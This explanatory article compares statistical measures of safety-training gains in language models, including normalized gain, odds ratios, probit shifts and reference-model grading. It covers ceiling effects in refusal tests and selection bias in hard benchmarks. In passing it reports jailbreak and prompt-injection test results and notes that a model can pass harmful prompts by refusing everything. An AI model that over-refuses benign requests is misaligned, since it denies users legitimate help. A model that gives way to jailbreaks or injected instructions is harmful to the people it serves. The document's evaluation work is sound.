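The argument about measurement error also applies to language models, since it depends only on the arithmetic. A g of 0.5 was not equally difficult for students to achieve from every baseline, so it may not be for models either. But the student studies don't show whether it would be harder for models to achieve from a low baseline or a high one.

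The results for Cohen's d don't carry over either. In a class, s measures how much the students differ from one another. A safety test has one model and many prompts, and each response passes or fails. The standard deviation of these results is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, so it depends only on p. Computing s this way for the three invented models gives the following values.

| Model | Pass rates | Raw gain | g | d |
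|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% to 70% | 30 points | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 80% to 90% | 10 points | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| C | 96% to 99% | 3 points | 0.75 | 0.19 |

C has the largest gain by g and the smallest by d. A strong model's scores are less spread out, which makes d larger for the same raw gain, as Nissen and colleagues pointed out for classes near the maximum score. But C's raw gain is one-tenth of A's, and the smaller spread does not make up for that. An evaluator could instead divide by the spread of pass rates among the models, but then every raw gain would have the same divisor, and d would rank the models as raw gain does.

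The small number of models is another difficulty. Nissen and colleagues had 89 courses, whereas Zbib and colleagues had five models, a typical number for a study that has to train each one. With five data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.43, which was clear evidence among 89 courses, would be almost no evidence among five models.

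Many of the models are also related. Developers build new models from earlier ones, train them on similar data and copy each other's methods, so two models from one family may respond to safety training in nearly the same way. In the study by Zbib and colleagues, the two versions of Qwen had almost the same raw gain. They provide less information than two unrelated models would, so a correlation that treats them as independent overstates the evidence. Courses at the same university can be related too, but Nissen and colleagues had data from 17 institutions.

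In language models, general capability may be the counterpart of scientific reasoning. A more capable model might recognize harmful requests better before training and also learn more from each training example. It would then have a higher baseline and a higher g, even if the baseline had no effect on how well the training worked. Coletta and Steinert's advice would be to report a measure of general ability beside g, such as the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With only a few models, though, an evaluator can't separate the effect of capability from that of the baseline, because the more capable models may also have higher baselines.

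In the little evidence available from models, higher baselines went with lower g, the opposite of what Nissen and colleagues found in physics courses. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, the larger model had the higher baseline and the lower g. Among the Arabic-capable models, g was about 0.44 for ALLaM, which had the highest baseline, and about 0.75 for the Qwen model with the lowest. But the Arabic-capable models all finished at about the same refusal rate, so g had to be higher for those that started lower, as it was for Dringoli's students.

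## Other measures of change: failure ratios, odds and latent shifts

Normalized gain is constant across baselines only if training repairs every failure with the same probability. The other measures are constant under other assumptions about what training does, and they rank models A, B and C differently. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing an assumption, which evaluators can often check against what they know about the training.

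### Raw gain and the ratio of pass rates

Raw gain, p1 − p0, is the same for every model when training fixes a block of prompts that all of them failed. Suppose 40 of the 400 test prompts concern a new drug that no model had learned to treat as dangerous. If training teaches every model to refuse these prompts and changes nothing else, each model gains 10 percentage points, however well it did on the other 360.

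This breaks down when a strong model already passes some of the prompts in the block. Model C failed only 16 prompts, so it can't have failed all 40 in the block.

The ratio of pass rates, p1/p0, is 1.75 for A, 1.13 for B and 1.03 for C. It is the same for every model when the training removes a cause of failure that all the models shared. Suppose a fifth of the prompts use a jailbreak that defeats every model, and the training makes models handle these prompts as well as ordinary ones. A model that handles 50% of ordinary prompts rises from 40% to 50%, and one that handles 95% rises from 76% to 95%. The training multiplies both pass rates by 1.25, although g is 0.17 for the first model and 0.79 for the second.

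In this example no model can start above 80%, because all of them fail a fifth of the test. A model can achieve a ratio of 1.75, as A did, only if its baseline is 57% or less. The same ratio would put B at 140%.

The ratio of pass rates is more useful when training makes a model less safe. Suppose extra training on harmless data turns 5% of each model's passes into failures. A's pass rate falls from 40% to 38% and C's from 96% to 91.2%, a ratio of 0.95 for both. But A's failure rate rises from 60% to 62%, while C's more than doubles, from 4% to 8.8%. Comparing failure rates makes C look far more fragile, though both models lost the same share of their passes.

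### Failure ratios and nines of safety

The ratio of failure rates, q1/q0, is 0.50 for A and B and 0.25 for C. It equals 1 − g, so it ranks models the same way normalized gain does and depends on the same assumption. Its logarithm is easier to work with because reductions can then be combined by addition instead of multiplication.

The mathematician Terence Tao suggested a unit for this in *Nines of safety* (2021). An activity with failure rate q has −log10(q) nines of safety, so a pass rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. On this scale 98% and 99% are 0.3 nines apart, while 50% and 51% are only about 0.01 apart. Training took A from 0.2 nines to 0.5, B from 0.7 to 1.0, and C from 1.4 to 2.0. A and B each gained 0.3 nines, and C gained 0.6.

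A precaution that works independently of the others adds the same number of nines whatever the starting pass rate. Halving the failures adds 0.3 nines, and a filter that catches 90% of the remaining unsafe responses adds 1. Together they would raise B from 0.7 nines to 2.0, a pass rate of 99%.

This addition fails when the precautions share a weakness. Tao's example is a workforce in which some people always do a task flawlessly and the rest always fail. Asking one randomly chosen worker to repeat the task adds no risk, because a worker who succeeds once always succeeds. Safety training can have the same problem. If B's training removed half its failures by teaching it to spot blatant requests, a second round on similar data might fix none of the 40 that remain and so add no nines.

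Nines also help predict what happens when users try repeatedly. At high pass rates, a model loses about one nine over ten independent attempts. This table gives the chance that at least one of ten harmful requests gets an unsafe response.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.99% | 97% |
| B | 89% | 65% |
| C | 34% | 10% |

A's 30-point gain makes almost no difference to the chance that a user succeeds at least once in ten tries, whereas C's 3-point gain cuts it by more than two thirds. The calculation assumes independent attempts, but a user who rewords one request ten times will tend to get the same result each time.

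### Hidden scores, odds ratios and probit shifts

The odds ratio and the probit shift treat each pass or failure as the result of a hidden score, which is higher the more strongly the model leans toward handling the prompt safely. A response passes if its score is above a fixed threshold. A model's scores vary around an average, and its pass rate is the share above the threshold. Training is assumed to raise all the scores by the same amount.

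The same shift then produces different raw gains at different baselines. At a baseline of 50%, many scores lie just below the threshold, so a small shift moves them above it, whereas at 96% few scores are left below it. If the scores follow a normal curve, a shift of half a standard deviation raises a refusal rate of 50% to 69% and a rate of 96% to 98.8%.

The probit shift measures this movement in standard deviations:

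probit shift = z(p1) − z(p0)

Here z(p) is how far the model's average score is above the threshold, in standard deviations, when a share p of the scores pass. A's average was 0.25 below the threshold before training and 0.52 above it afterwards, a shift of 0.78. B's average rose from 0.84 to 1.28 above the threshold, a shift of 0.44, and C's rose from 1.75 to 2.33 above it, a shift of 0.58.

If the scores instead follow a logistic curve, which looks much like a normal curve but has thicker tails, the average's distance from the threshold is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). The expression inside the logarithm is the odds of passing. A pass rate of 80% gives odds of 4, or four passes for every failure. Shifting the scores multiplies the odds by a constant factor, the odds ratio:

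odds ratio = [p1/(1 − p1)] / [p0/(1 − p0)]

The odds ratio is 3.5 for A, 2.25 for B and 4.125 for C. Its logarithm, the logit shift, is 1.25, 0.81 and 1.42.

Neither shift can predict a pass rate above 100%. Both also rank models the same way whether the evaluator counts passes or failures, because swapping the two only reverses the sign of the shift. The simple ratios, however, put A first when the evaluator counts passes and C first when the evaluator counts failures.

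### How normalized gain behaves under a constant logit shift

If training shifts every model's logit by the same amount, g can't be constant. Let d be the logit shift (not Cohen's d). The odds after training are e^d times the odds before, and solving for the failure rate gives

q1 = q0 / (1 + p0(e^d − 1))

Since g = 1 − q1/q0,

g = p0(e^d − 1) / (1 + p0(e^d − 1))

In this formula, g rises with the baseline p0. This table shows the effect of d = 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

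| Baseline | Pass rate after training | Raw gain | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 points | 0.15 |
| 40% | 64.4% | 24.4 points | 0.41 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 points | 0.58 |
| 96% | 98.5% | 2.5 points | 0.62 |

As the baseline approaches 100%, g approaches 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. An evaluator who compared the first and last rows by g would conclude that training was four times as good for the model in the last row, though both models received the same shift. Raw gain would also mislead, because the same shift produces the largest gain at baselines near the middle and small gains at both ends.

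In the physics course that Christman and colleagues studied, a constant odds ratio describes the results much better than a constant g does. At the three baselines they reported, an odds ratio of 4 would give g values of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.57, and the students' actual values were 0.26, 0.51 and 0.57.

A constant probit shift makes g rise even faster, because the normal curve thins out so quickly far from its center. Cook (2019), in *nines and sigmas*, gives an approximate conversion from s, the number of standard deviations, to n, the number of nines:

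n ≈ (0.47 + 0.42s)²

Because of the square, each further standard deviation adds more nines than the last. Moving from 1 to 2 adds about 0.8, and moving from 2 to 3 adds about 1.2. Under a constant logit shift, the nines gained level off instead, at 0.43 for d = 1. This is why A and C swap order between the two measures. Removing three quarters of a small number of failures takes a large shift on the logistic curve but a more modest one on the normal curve.

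The two curves are almost indistinguishable near 50%. They differ in the tails, where C is, and a test with few failures has little data there. More generally, Cook doubts that the normal curve suits rare events, because it often fits the middle of a distribution well and the tails badly.

The hidden-score assumption can fail, for example, if C's 16 failures all come from one neglected topic and every other score is far above the threshold. Training on that topic would move only those few scores, so a shift of 0.58 for the whole curve would not describe the change and couldn't be used to predict what the same training would do for A.

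Models can also differ in the spread of their scores. Suppose two models start at 80% and training raises every score by one unit. If one model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the other's have a standard deviation of 2, the first model rises to 96.7% and the second to 91.0%. Their probit shifts are 1.0 and 0.5, even though training raised both models' scores by the same amount.

The odds ratio has a similar weakness when a test mixes easy and difficult prompts. Suppose training multiplies the odds of passing by 9 on every prompt, and two models have a baseline of 50%. The first model passes each prompt half the time, so its pass rate rises to 90%, an odds ratio of 9. The second passes half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its pass rates on the two halves rise to 98.8% and 50%, which average 74.4%, so the odds ratio for the whole test is only 2.9.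 The failure ratio avoids this problem because training that halves the failures in each part of a test also halves them overall.

### The three models under every measure

This table collects the results. The last column uses each measure to predict the pass rate A would have reached with C's training.

| Measure | A | B | C | Order | A with C's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 30 points | 10 points | 3 points | A, B, C | 43% |
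| Ratio of pass rates | 1.75 | 1.13 | 1.03 | A, B, C | 41% |
| Normalized gain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | C, then A and B tied | 85% |
| Ratio of failure rates (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | C, then A and B tied | 85% |
| Nines gained | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | C, then A and B tied | 85% |
| Odds ratio | 3.5 | 2.25 | 4.125 | C, A, B | 73% |
| Probit shift | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.58 | A, C, B | 63% |

A reached 70% with its own training. It would have done better with C's training according to the failure ratio and the odds ratio, and worse according to the probit shift, the raw gain and the ratio of pass rates. The predictions range from 41% to 85%, although all of them use the same before-and-after results for C. The odds ratio gives 73% and the probit shift gives 63% only because they assume different, though similar, curves.

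The order of A and B varies less across the measures. B never ranks above A, and it ties with A only on the measures based on failures. Nearly all the differences between the rankings are in where C is placed.

The choice of measure can also change the ranking of real results. In OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-5 update, responses about psychosis and mania improved more than responses about emotional reliance on the chatbot when measured by raw gain (65 points against 47) and probit shift (2.02 against 1.88). Responses about emotional reliance improved more when measured by g (0.94 against 0.89) and very slightly more by odds ratio (32 against 31).

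If one model starts with a lower pass rate than another and finishes at least as high, it gained more by all these measures, because each one rises with the final pass rate and falls as the baseline rises. This happened in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, where the smaller of the two models started with more failures and ended with fewer. Its odds ratio was about 25, against 4 to 6 for the larger model. An evaluator can check for this case first and, if it holds, skip the choice between measures.

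### The medical debate: counting the living or the dead

Medical researchers have argued about the same choice for decades, because doctors have to apply trial results to patients whose risks differ from the participants'. Suppose a drug cuts deaths in a trial from 20% to 10%, and a doctor has a patient whose risk of dying is 2%. The drug halved the risk of death in the trial, and halving this patient's risk gives 1%. It also raised survival from 80% to 90%, a factor of 1.125, but multiplying this patient's 98% chance of survival by 1.125 gives an impossible 110%.

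Huitfeldt (2022) recounts in *Mindel C. Sheps* that many clinicians prefer the first calculation and that the *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends it. Statisticians have tended to be uneasy with such ratios because they can produce impossible probabilities and because the answer depends on which outcome one counts.

Mindel Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, proposed a solution in her 1958 paper "Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?" She argued that the denominator should be the people on whom the treatment can act. A polio vaccine can help only people who would otherwise have caught polio. If the vaccine never causes polio, the relative fall in cases is the share of those people it protected. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have survived, so the relative fall in survivors measures its effect in the same way, while the relative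 rise in deaths does not.

Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, worked out when Sheps's measures stay constant between groups. They describe hidden traits, which they call switches, that determine whether a treatment affects a person. For example, penicillin might prevent rheumatic fever in every patient whose throat infection comes from a susceptible strain of bacteria. If that strain is equally common in two groups and unrelated to the patients' other risks, the ratio of fever rates with and without penicillin is the same in both. Penicillin might also cause a severe allergic reaction in everyone who carries a certain gene. Under the same conditions, the ratio that stays constant is that of the shares of people who have no reaction with and without penicillin.

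The choice of measure can change a medical decision. An Israeli study found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider a patient whose risk was already 1%. If the vaccine multiplies that risk by 3.2, it rises to 3.2%, which might be reason enough to refuse the vaccine. If the vaccine instead harms the 0.0027% of people who carry a particular switch, the risk rises to about 1.0027%.

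Sheps's recommended measure amounts to normalized gain for treatments that help and the ratio of pass rates for treatments that harm. Statisticians later combined the two into the switch relative risk, which uses a different formula depending on whether the treatment helps or harms. Apart from its sign, one version of it is identical to normalized change, which Marx and Cummings devised for physics students. Huitfeldt and colleagues also derived weights for averaging the switch relative risk over groups. They weight gains by initial failures and losses by initial passes, so random one-point movements around a baseline of 98% average out to zero instead of looking like progress.

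Sheps's reasoning depends on facts about biology. The reverse kind of switch would decide the outcome for people who go untreated. For example, a strain of bacteria might always cause rheumatic fever unless the patient takes penicillin, or a gene might prevent every allergic reaction unless its carrier takes penicillin. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider such switches implausible. Nearly all our ancestors lived without penicillin, so a gene that protected them from all allergies would have spread to everyone long ago and could not explain why people differ today.

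That argument doesn't apply to language models, which have no such history. A jailbreak that defeats every model not trained specifically against it is the reverse kind of switch, since going without the training guarantees a failure. In that case the ratio of pass rates is constant and g is not. The medical debate therefore doesn't establish normalized gain as the right measure for safety training, but it does teach that the choice of measure should depend on how a treatment works, not on convenience.

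The same paper argues against choosing the odds ratio by default. In response to a claim by Doi and colleagues that the odds ratio is independent of baseline risk, Huitfeldt and colleagues proved that if two groups have equally common switches, their odds ratios can match only when the groups have the same baseline risk or the treatment does nothing. The theorem excludes one explanation for a constant odds ratio, but it doesn't show that odds ratios always vary, as the physics students illustrate. A hidden-score mechanism could keep the odds ratio constant, and Huitfeldt and colleagues caution against generalizing too far from their proof.

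Their case for Sheps's measures is also theoretical. They cite good evidence that the ratio of bad outcomes is stable for treatments that reduce risk, but they leave testing the matching claim for treatments that increase risk to future work. They also assume that a treatment never works in the opposite direction and that the switches are unrelated to baseline risk. Both assumptions are strong for safety training, because it can make a model fail prompts it used to pass, and a strong model's few remaining failures may be harder to fix.

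Evaluators of language models can examine the mechanism more directly than doctors can, because they can give the same prompt to the model before and after training, while doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. If C's 12 repaired failures all involved one jailbreak, that would be evidence for a removed obstacle. If they were scattered over every topic, a general shift or an equal chance of repair would be more plausible, but twelve prompts are too few to distinguish between those two.

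### Scoring against a reference model

Buyers often can't compute a model's gain because they can't obtain its earlier version, but they can compare its failures with another model's. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, does this in AILuminate, a safety test covering 12 categories of hazard. The benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, and MLCommons keeps half of them private for official testing.

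The benchmark introduced in *AILuminate* (2025) bases a model's grade on the percentage of its responses that violate the safety standard, divided by the percentage for a reference system.

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Poor | 3 times as many or more |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | Half as many or fewer |
| Excellent | No comparison: at most 0.1% of responses |

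The reference comes from the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, meaning that outsiders can download them. Its score is the worse of their two scores, so at least two such models always earn a grade of Good or better.

If the reference failed on 5% of prompts, A's failure rate would be 12 times the reference's before A was trained and 6 times after, so A would be graded Poor both times. B would go from 4 times to 2 times, or from Poor to Fair. C would go from 0.8 to 0.2, or from Good to Very Good. A and B both halved their failures, but A's grade stayed the same while B's improved. The grade describes how safe a model is now, which is what a buyer needs, but it doesn't measure well what the training achieved.

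The ratios behind the grades can still measure the gain if the reference is the same on both occasions, because dividing the later ratio by the earlier one then leaves q1/q0, the model's own failure ratio. But the reference changes as better small models appear, which *AILuminate* presents as an advantage because it raises expectations over time. If the reference's failure rate fell from 5% to 2.5% while B's fell from 20% to 10%, B would have 4 times as many failures as the reference both times and would remain Poor, so the grades would not show its improvement.

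Readers can learn little about the size of a change from grades alone. In the English results of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large was graded Fair on its own and Good with a filter that moderated its output. The filter could have removed almost none of the violations, if the ratio fell from just above 1.5 to just below it, or as many as 83%, if it fell from nearly 3 to just over 0.5.

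Most systems fall in the middle of such a scale because the reference is a good model. Eight of the 15 English systems were Good, four were Very Good, two were Fair and one was Poor. When MLCommons applied the same rule to 15 anonymous systems in a trial Chinese version, ten were Good. None of the 30 results was Excellent, the only grade with a fixed standard. Its limit of 0.1% is three nines of safety, so C, at 99%, would have to cut its failures by nine tenths to reach it. MLCommons also warns that a good grade means a system's risk is no higher than that of the accessible reference models, not that the system is risk-free.

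## Ceiling effects: when a safety test is too easy to show a gain

Raw gain, normalized gain and the odds ratio are all calculated from pass rates, so none of them can show an improvement that leaves the pass rate unchanged. If a test contains only blatantly harmful requests, a mediocre model and an excellent one may both handle 399 of 400 safely. Training that turned the first into the second would then appear to have done nothing. This is the ceiling effect, in which real differences between models are hidden because their scores are close to the test's maximum. A test is saturated when nearly all the models compared score near that maximum.

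A flat score can also mean that the model has stopped improving. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart by giving the same models a harder test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on several versions of HealthBench, which grades chatbots' answers about health against a list of criteria. From GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the score stayed at 95.5 out of 100 on the Consensus version, but rose from 33.1 to 36.6 on HealthBench Hard and from 60.5 to 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses. Astra had improved, and the Consensus version was probably too easy to show it. If all the scores had stayed flat, a limit in the model would have been the more likely explanation.

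### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which testing researchers developed for exams, describes when a ceiling appears. It places test takers and questions on one scale, giving each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty. On a safety test, the test takers are models, the questions are prompts, and ability means how reliably a model handles harmful requests safely. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of passing depends only on the difference between the two:

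p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In the logistic hidden-score model with a separate difficulty for each prompt, the logit of the pass probability is a tested model's ability minus the prompt's difficulty. A tested model passes half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 98% of the time when it is four units higher.

The equation fits real safety data fairly well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, an analysis of the test of that name, fits it to 36,450 responses, one from each of 81 models to each of 450 prompts. The lab estimated the models' abilities and the prompts' difficulties from 80% of the responses and used them to predict the rest. In about 90% of pairs of one pass and one failure, the equation gave the pass a higher probability of passing. But XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous,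 and a single ability can't describe a model that passes the harmful prompts by refusing everything. The lab also marks the test as saturated.

Suppose that training raises a model's ability from 0.5 to 1.5, and evaluators test it on 400 easy prompts and 400 hard ones.

| Prompts | Difficulty | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Raw gain | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −4 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.7 points | 0.63 |
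| Hard | 0 | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 0.52 |

The model and the training are the same in both rows, but the raw gain is nearly 30 times as large on the hard prompts. Normalized gain differs much less between the rows, though it is higher on the easy prompts. The result on the easy prompts is also fragile, because failures there fall only from about four to about two, compared with about 151 to 73 on the hard prompts.

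A test can appear to leave plenty of room for improvement even when half its prompts are saturated. If the evaluators combine the two sets into one test of 800 prompts, the pass rate rises from 81% to 91%, although half the prompts contribute almost nothing to the gain. The raw gain falls from 20 points on the hard prompts to 10 on the combined test, while g stays at 0.52. Prompts that a model passes both before and after training dilute the raw gain but don't affect g, which depends only on the failures. This is an advantage of g because many safety tests contain prompts that every modern model handles.

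A harder test can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that every prompt on the original list was equally difficult, and evaluators replace the list with harder prompts on which C's baseline is 50%. The Rasch model predicts these results for the three models:

| Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Raw gain | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7% | 8.9% | 6 points | 0.06 |
| B | 14.3% | 27.3% | 13 points | 0.15 |
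| C | 50.0% | 80.5% | 30 points | 0.61 |

C had the smallest raw gain on the original test but has the largest on this one. A and B had the same normalized gain on the original test, but B's is now more than twice A's. Only the odds ratios stay the same, because the Rasch model assumes a constant logit shift. A now has the opposite problem, a floor effect, in which scores cluster near zero. No single level of difficulty suits all three models, so a test that compares them needs prompts ranging from easy to hard.

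### How much each prompt reveals

Item response theory also measures how much a prompt reveals about a model's ability. Near a pass rate of p, a small increase in ability raises the pass rate by p(1 − p) times that increase. The random variation in a single pass or failure, measured as a variance, is also p(1 − p). The information in one response is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

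information per prompt = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

A test prompt gives the most information about a model when the model passes it 50% of the time, because the outcome is then least predictable. At a pass rate of 99%, the evaluator almost always sees a pass, and would almost always see one from a slightly better or worse model too.

| Pass rate | Information per prompt | Prompts needed to match 400 at 50% |
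|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 625 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1,111 |
| 96% | 0.038 | 2,604 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 10,101 |

Evaluators need about 25 times as many prompts at a score of 99% as at 50% to measure ability equally well. The 400 prompts on which C scored 99% give about as much information as 16 prompts at 50% would.

This scarcity of failures makes it harder to compare ability, or anything that depends on the ratio of failures, such as g. It doesn't affect the pass rate in the same way. With 400 prompts, the typical random error in a pass rate is about 2.5 percentage points at 50% and only 0.5 points at 99%. A saturated test can therefore still show how many unsafe responses C will give to similar requests, but finding out whether C's training was better than another method requires harder prompts.

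### OpenAI's harder tests

OpenAI ran into this ceiling effect before GPT-5. Its safety report for o1, quoted in thezvi's blog post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, said that o1 and GPT-4o performed "close to perfectly" on its standard refusal test. OpenAI added a harder "challenge" set alongside that test.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that the standard set had become "relatively saturated" and "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". The company planned to stop publishing its results on that set soon. The replacement, Production Benchmarks, uses realistic conversations with several rounds of messages.

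Results in the same card show the difference. On the standard set, GPT-5's slower "thinking" model scored slightly below its predecessor, o3, on one category of personal data and slightly above it on another, and OpenAI attributed both differences to chance. On the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5's faster model was better than GPT-4o at handling requests for illicit help but worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, and OpenAI found these differences statistically significant.

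The jailbreak results in that card are still near the ceiling. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into prompts from its refusal test and measured how often each model avoided an unsafe response.

| Type of prompt | o3 | GPT-5 thinking | Raw gain | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit help and nonviolent crime | 98.5% | 99.5% | 1.0 points | 0.67 |
| Violence | 99.2% | 99.9% | 0.7 points | 0.88 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.4 points | 0.80 |
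| Sexual content | 99.1% | 99.5% | 0.4 points | 0.44 |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 thinking "generally performs on par with" o3. By g, GPT-5 thinking removed between 44% and 88% of o3's failures. Both descriptions fit the scores, but g is sensitive even to rounding when scores are this close to 100%. OpenAI rounded the scores to a tenth of a percentage point, so the true g for abuse, disinformation and hate could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.91. The baseline also has a large effect on g. GPT-5's faster model scored 94.8% on violent prompts against GPT-4o's 95.5%, a 0.7-point loss that gives a g of −0.16, while a 0.7-point gain gave GPT-5 thinking a g of 0.88.

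OpenAI has kept the Production Benchmarks through 2026, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, still has a section on challenging prompts. But models have also reached the maximum score on parts of the harder tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), three successive thinking models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, scored 100% on extremism. OpenAI introduced a newer test with simulated users partly because older tests were saturated, but it saturated just as quickly in one category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a mental health score of 81.8% for GPT-5.1 Instant and 100% for its successor, GPT-5.2 Instant.

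Other categories still have room to show a gain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8% on gore, and the gore scores are all consistent with a set of 65 prompts. If the set is that small, it still provides more than three times as much information about Sol's ability as 400 prompts would at a 99% pass rate.

Older scores also can't serve as baselines once a test is replaced or revised. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.4% on hate in OpenAI's May 2026 card and 100% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.2%. Using the May score as the baseline gives a gain of 7.8 points and a g of 0.81, but the August results show a loss of 1.8 points. OpenAI warns that its tests, graders and policies change, and that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards.

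For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, because recent models had saturated them. Astra resisted 99.79% of the automated attacks that replaced them, up from 96.23% for Sol. This is a g of 0.94, and the next model can improve by at most 0.21 percentage points. On a related test of whether users can override a developer's instructions, Astra already scores 99.99%.

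OpenAI also reported a harder measure by Gray Swan, a security company, which counts a defense as successful only if it withstands 15 attempts at the same scenario. The estimated success rate of attackers was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. This rule moves scores away from the ceiling, but it adds no information because it only combines 15 results into one. The additional information comes from collecting more responses, or from attackers who adapt after each failure, which makes later attempts harder to resist.

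A saturated test can still detect losses, because a model that scores 99.5% has almost the whole scale left to fall. OpenAI retested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check for losses. Losses do happen. In its November 2026 card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported adjusting what both new models refuse after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

### Anthropic's refusal tests

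Anthropic's standard test was also close to its ceiling by August 2025, when the harmless response rate was 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic described the improvement as slight, but the normalized gain, g, is 0.55.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic kept the standard tests and added a section of "experimental, higher-difficulty evaluations", covering both harmful requests and benign ones, which can reveal over-refusal. A later 2026 Anthropic card lists tests with single requests and with longer conversations, but has no separate section for higher difficulty.

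In Anthropic's September 2026 card, scores on single harmful requests are further from the ceiling. Even the best of the five recent Claude models scored 97.09%, lower than Opus 4.1 had a year earlier. Harder prompts could explain the drop, but so could a stricter grader, a changed policy or a real decline in safety. The older score therefore can't serve as a baseline for the newer models.

When two models score about the same overall, developers can still describe how the models' behavior differs. In June 2026, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6, but noted that Sonnet 5 raises concerns earlier in a conversation, for example by asking what a requested item is for before starting work on it. A pass rate can't show this difference if both models' responses pass. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8, with high harmless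 response rates and few refusals of benign requests.

### Prompts chosen because the old model failed them

OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases in which "our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". This finds difficult prompts efficiently, but it can favor the new model because of regression to the mean.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of responding safely to each of 1,000 prompts. In one run it fails about 100 of them, and evaluators make those 100 into a hard test. The model's score on these prompts in that run is 0%, because the evaluators chose only prompts it had failed. When they give the test to an identical copy of the model, the copy passes about 90 of the 100 prompts. It appears to have gained 90 points, for a g of 0.90, although nothing about the model has changed.

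Rerunning the old model on the 100 prompts removes this error, because the old model will also pass about 90 of them the second time. OpenAI's comparison scores come from the latest versions of its earlier models, which suggests the company reruns them.

Rerunning the old model doesn't help if its failures are consistent but specific to it. Suppose two equally safe models each fail a tenth of all prompts every time, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made from one model's failures, that model scores 0% on every run and the other scores about 90%. In practice, an equally safe successor from the same developer would score somewhere between the two, because successive models share many weaknesses.

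For GPT-6 Astra's main jailbreak test, OpenAI used automated attackers that it had instructed to get past GPT models. The company describes the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as "expected", because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned the attacks in training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data. This makes Astra's score more credible, but the earlier models are still at a disadvantage. OpenAI also reported in September that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. If the attackers developed those prompts against Sol, the raw gain of 32.5 points and the normalized gain (g) of 0.79 both overstate the improvement.

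The bias affects only comparisons with the models whose failures were selected for the test. Two later models can be compared fairly, unless one of them trained on the same cases. The bias also can't explain a newer model's lower score. In OpenAI's July results, GPT-5.1 scored 80.0% on gore and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8%. If selection affected that comparison, it would have favored Sol.

Difficult prompts are also a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI also had Sol write a new final response to each of a sample of past GPT-5.5 conversations, and used a grader to count the responses that broke its policies. On the hard prompts about sexual content, the pass rate rose slightly, from 94.4% to 94.8%, but in the simulated conversations, violations of the same policy rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. That increase in violations was one of only two changes that passed OpenAI's fairly lenient significance test.

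### When the true maximum is below 100%

Normalized gain assumes that a model could pass every prompt, but some tests make this impossible in practice. A list of harmful prompts may include a harmless request by mistake, and a grader that follows the label may mark a good answer as a failure. Other prompts are ambiguous, so reasonable people disagree about which responses are safe, as with the advice on safer injection that Anthropic's grader flagged.

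If M is the highest pass rate that a model can realistically reach, the headroom is M − p0, and the formula becomes

g = (p1 − p0) / (M − p0)

This table gives each model's g under three assumptions about the maximum.

| Model | M = 100% | M = 99.5% | M = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

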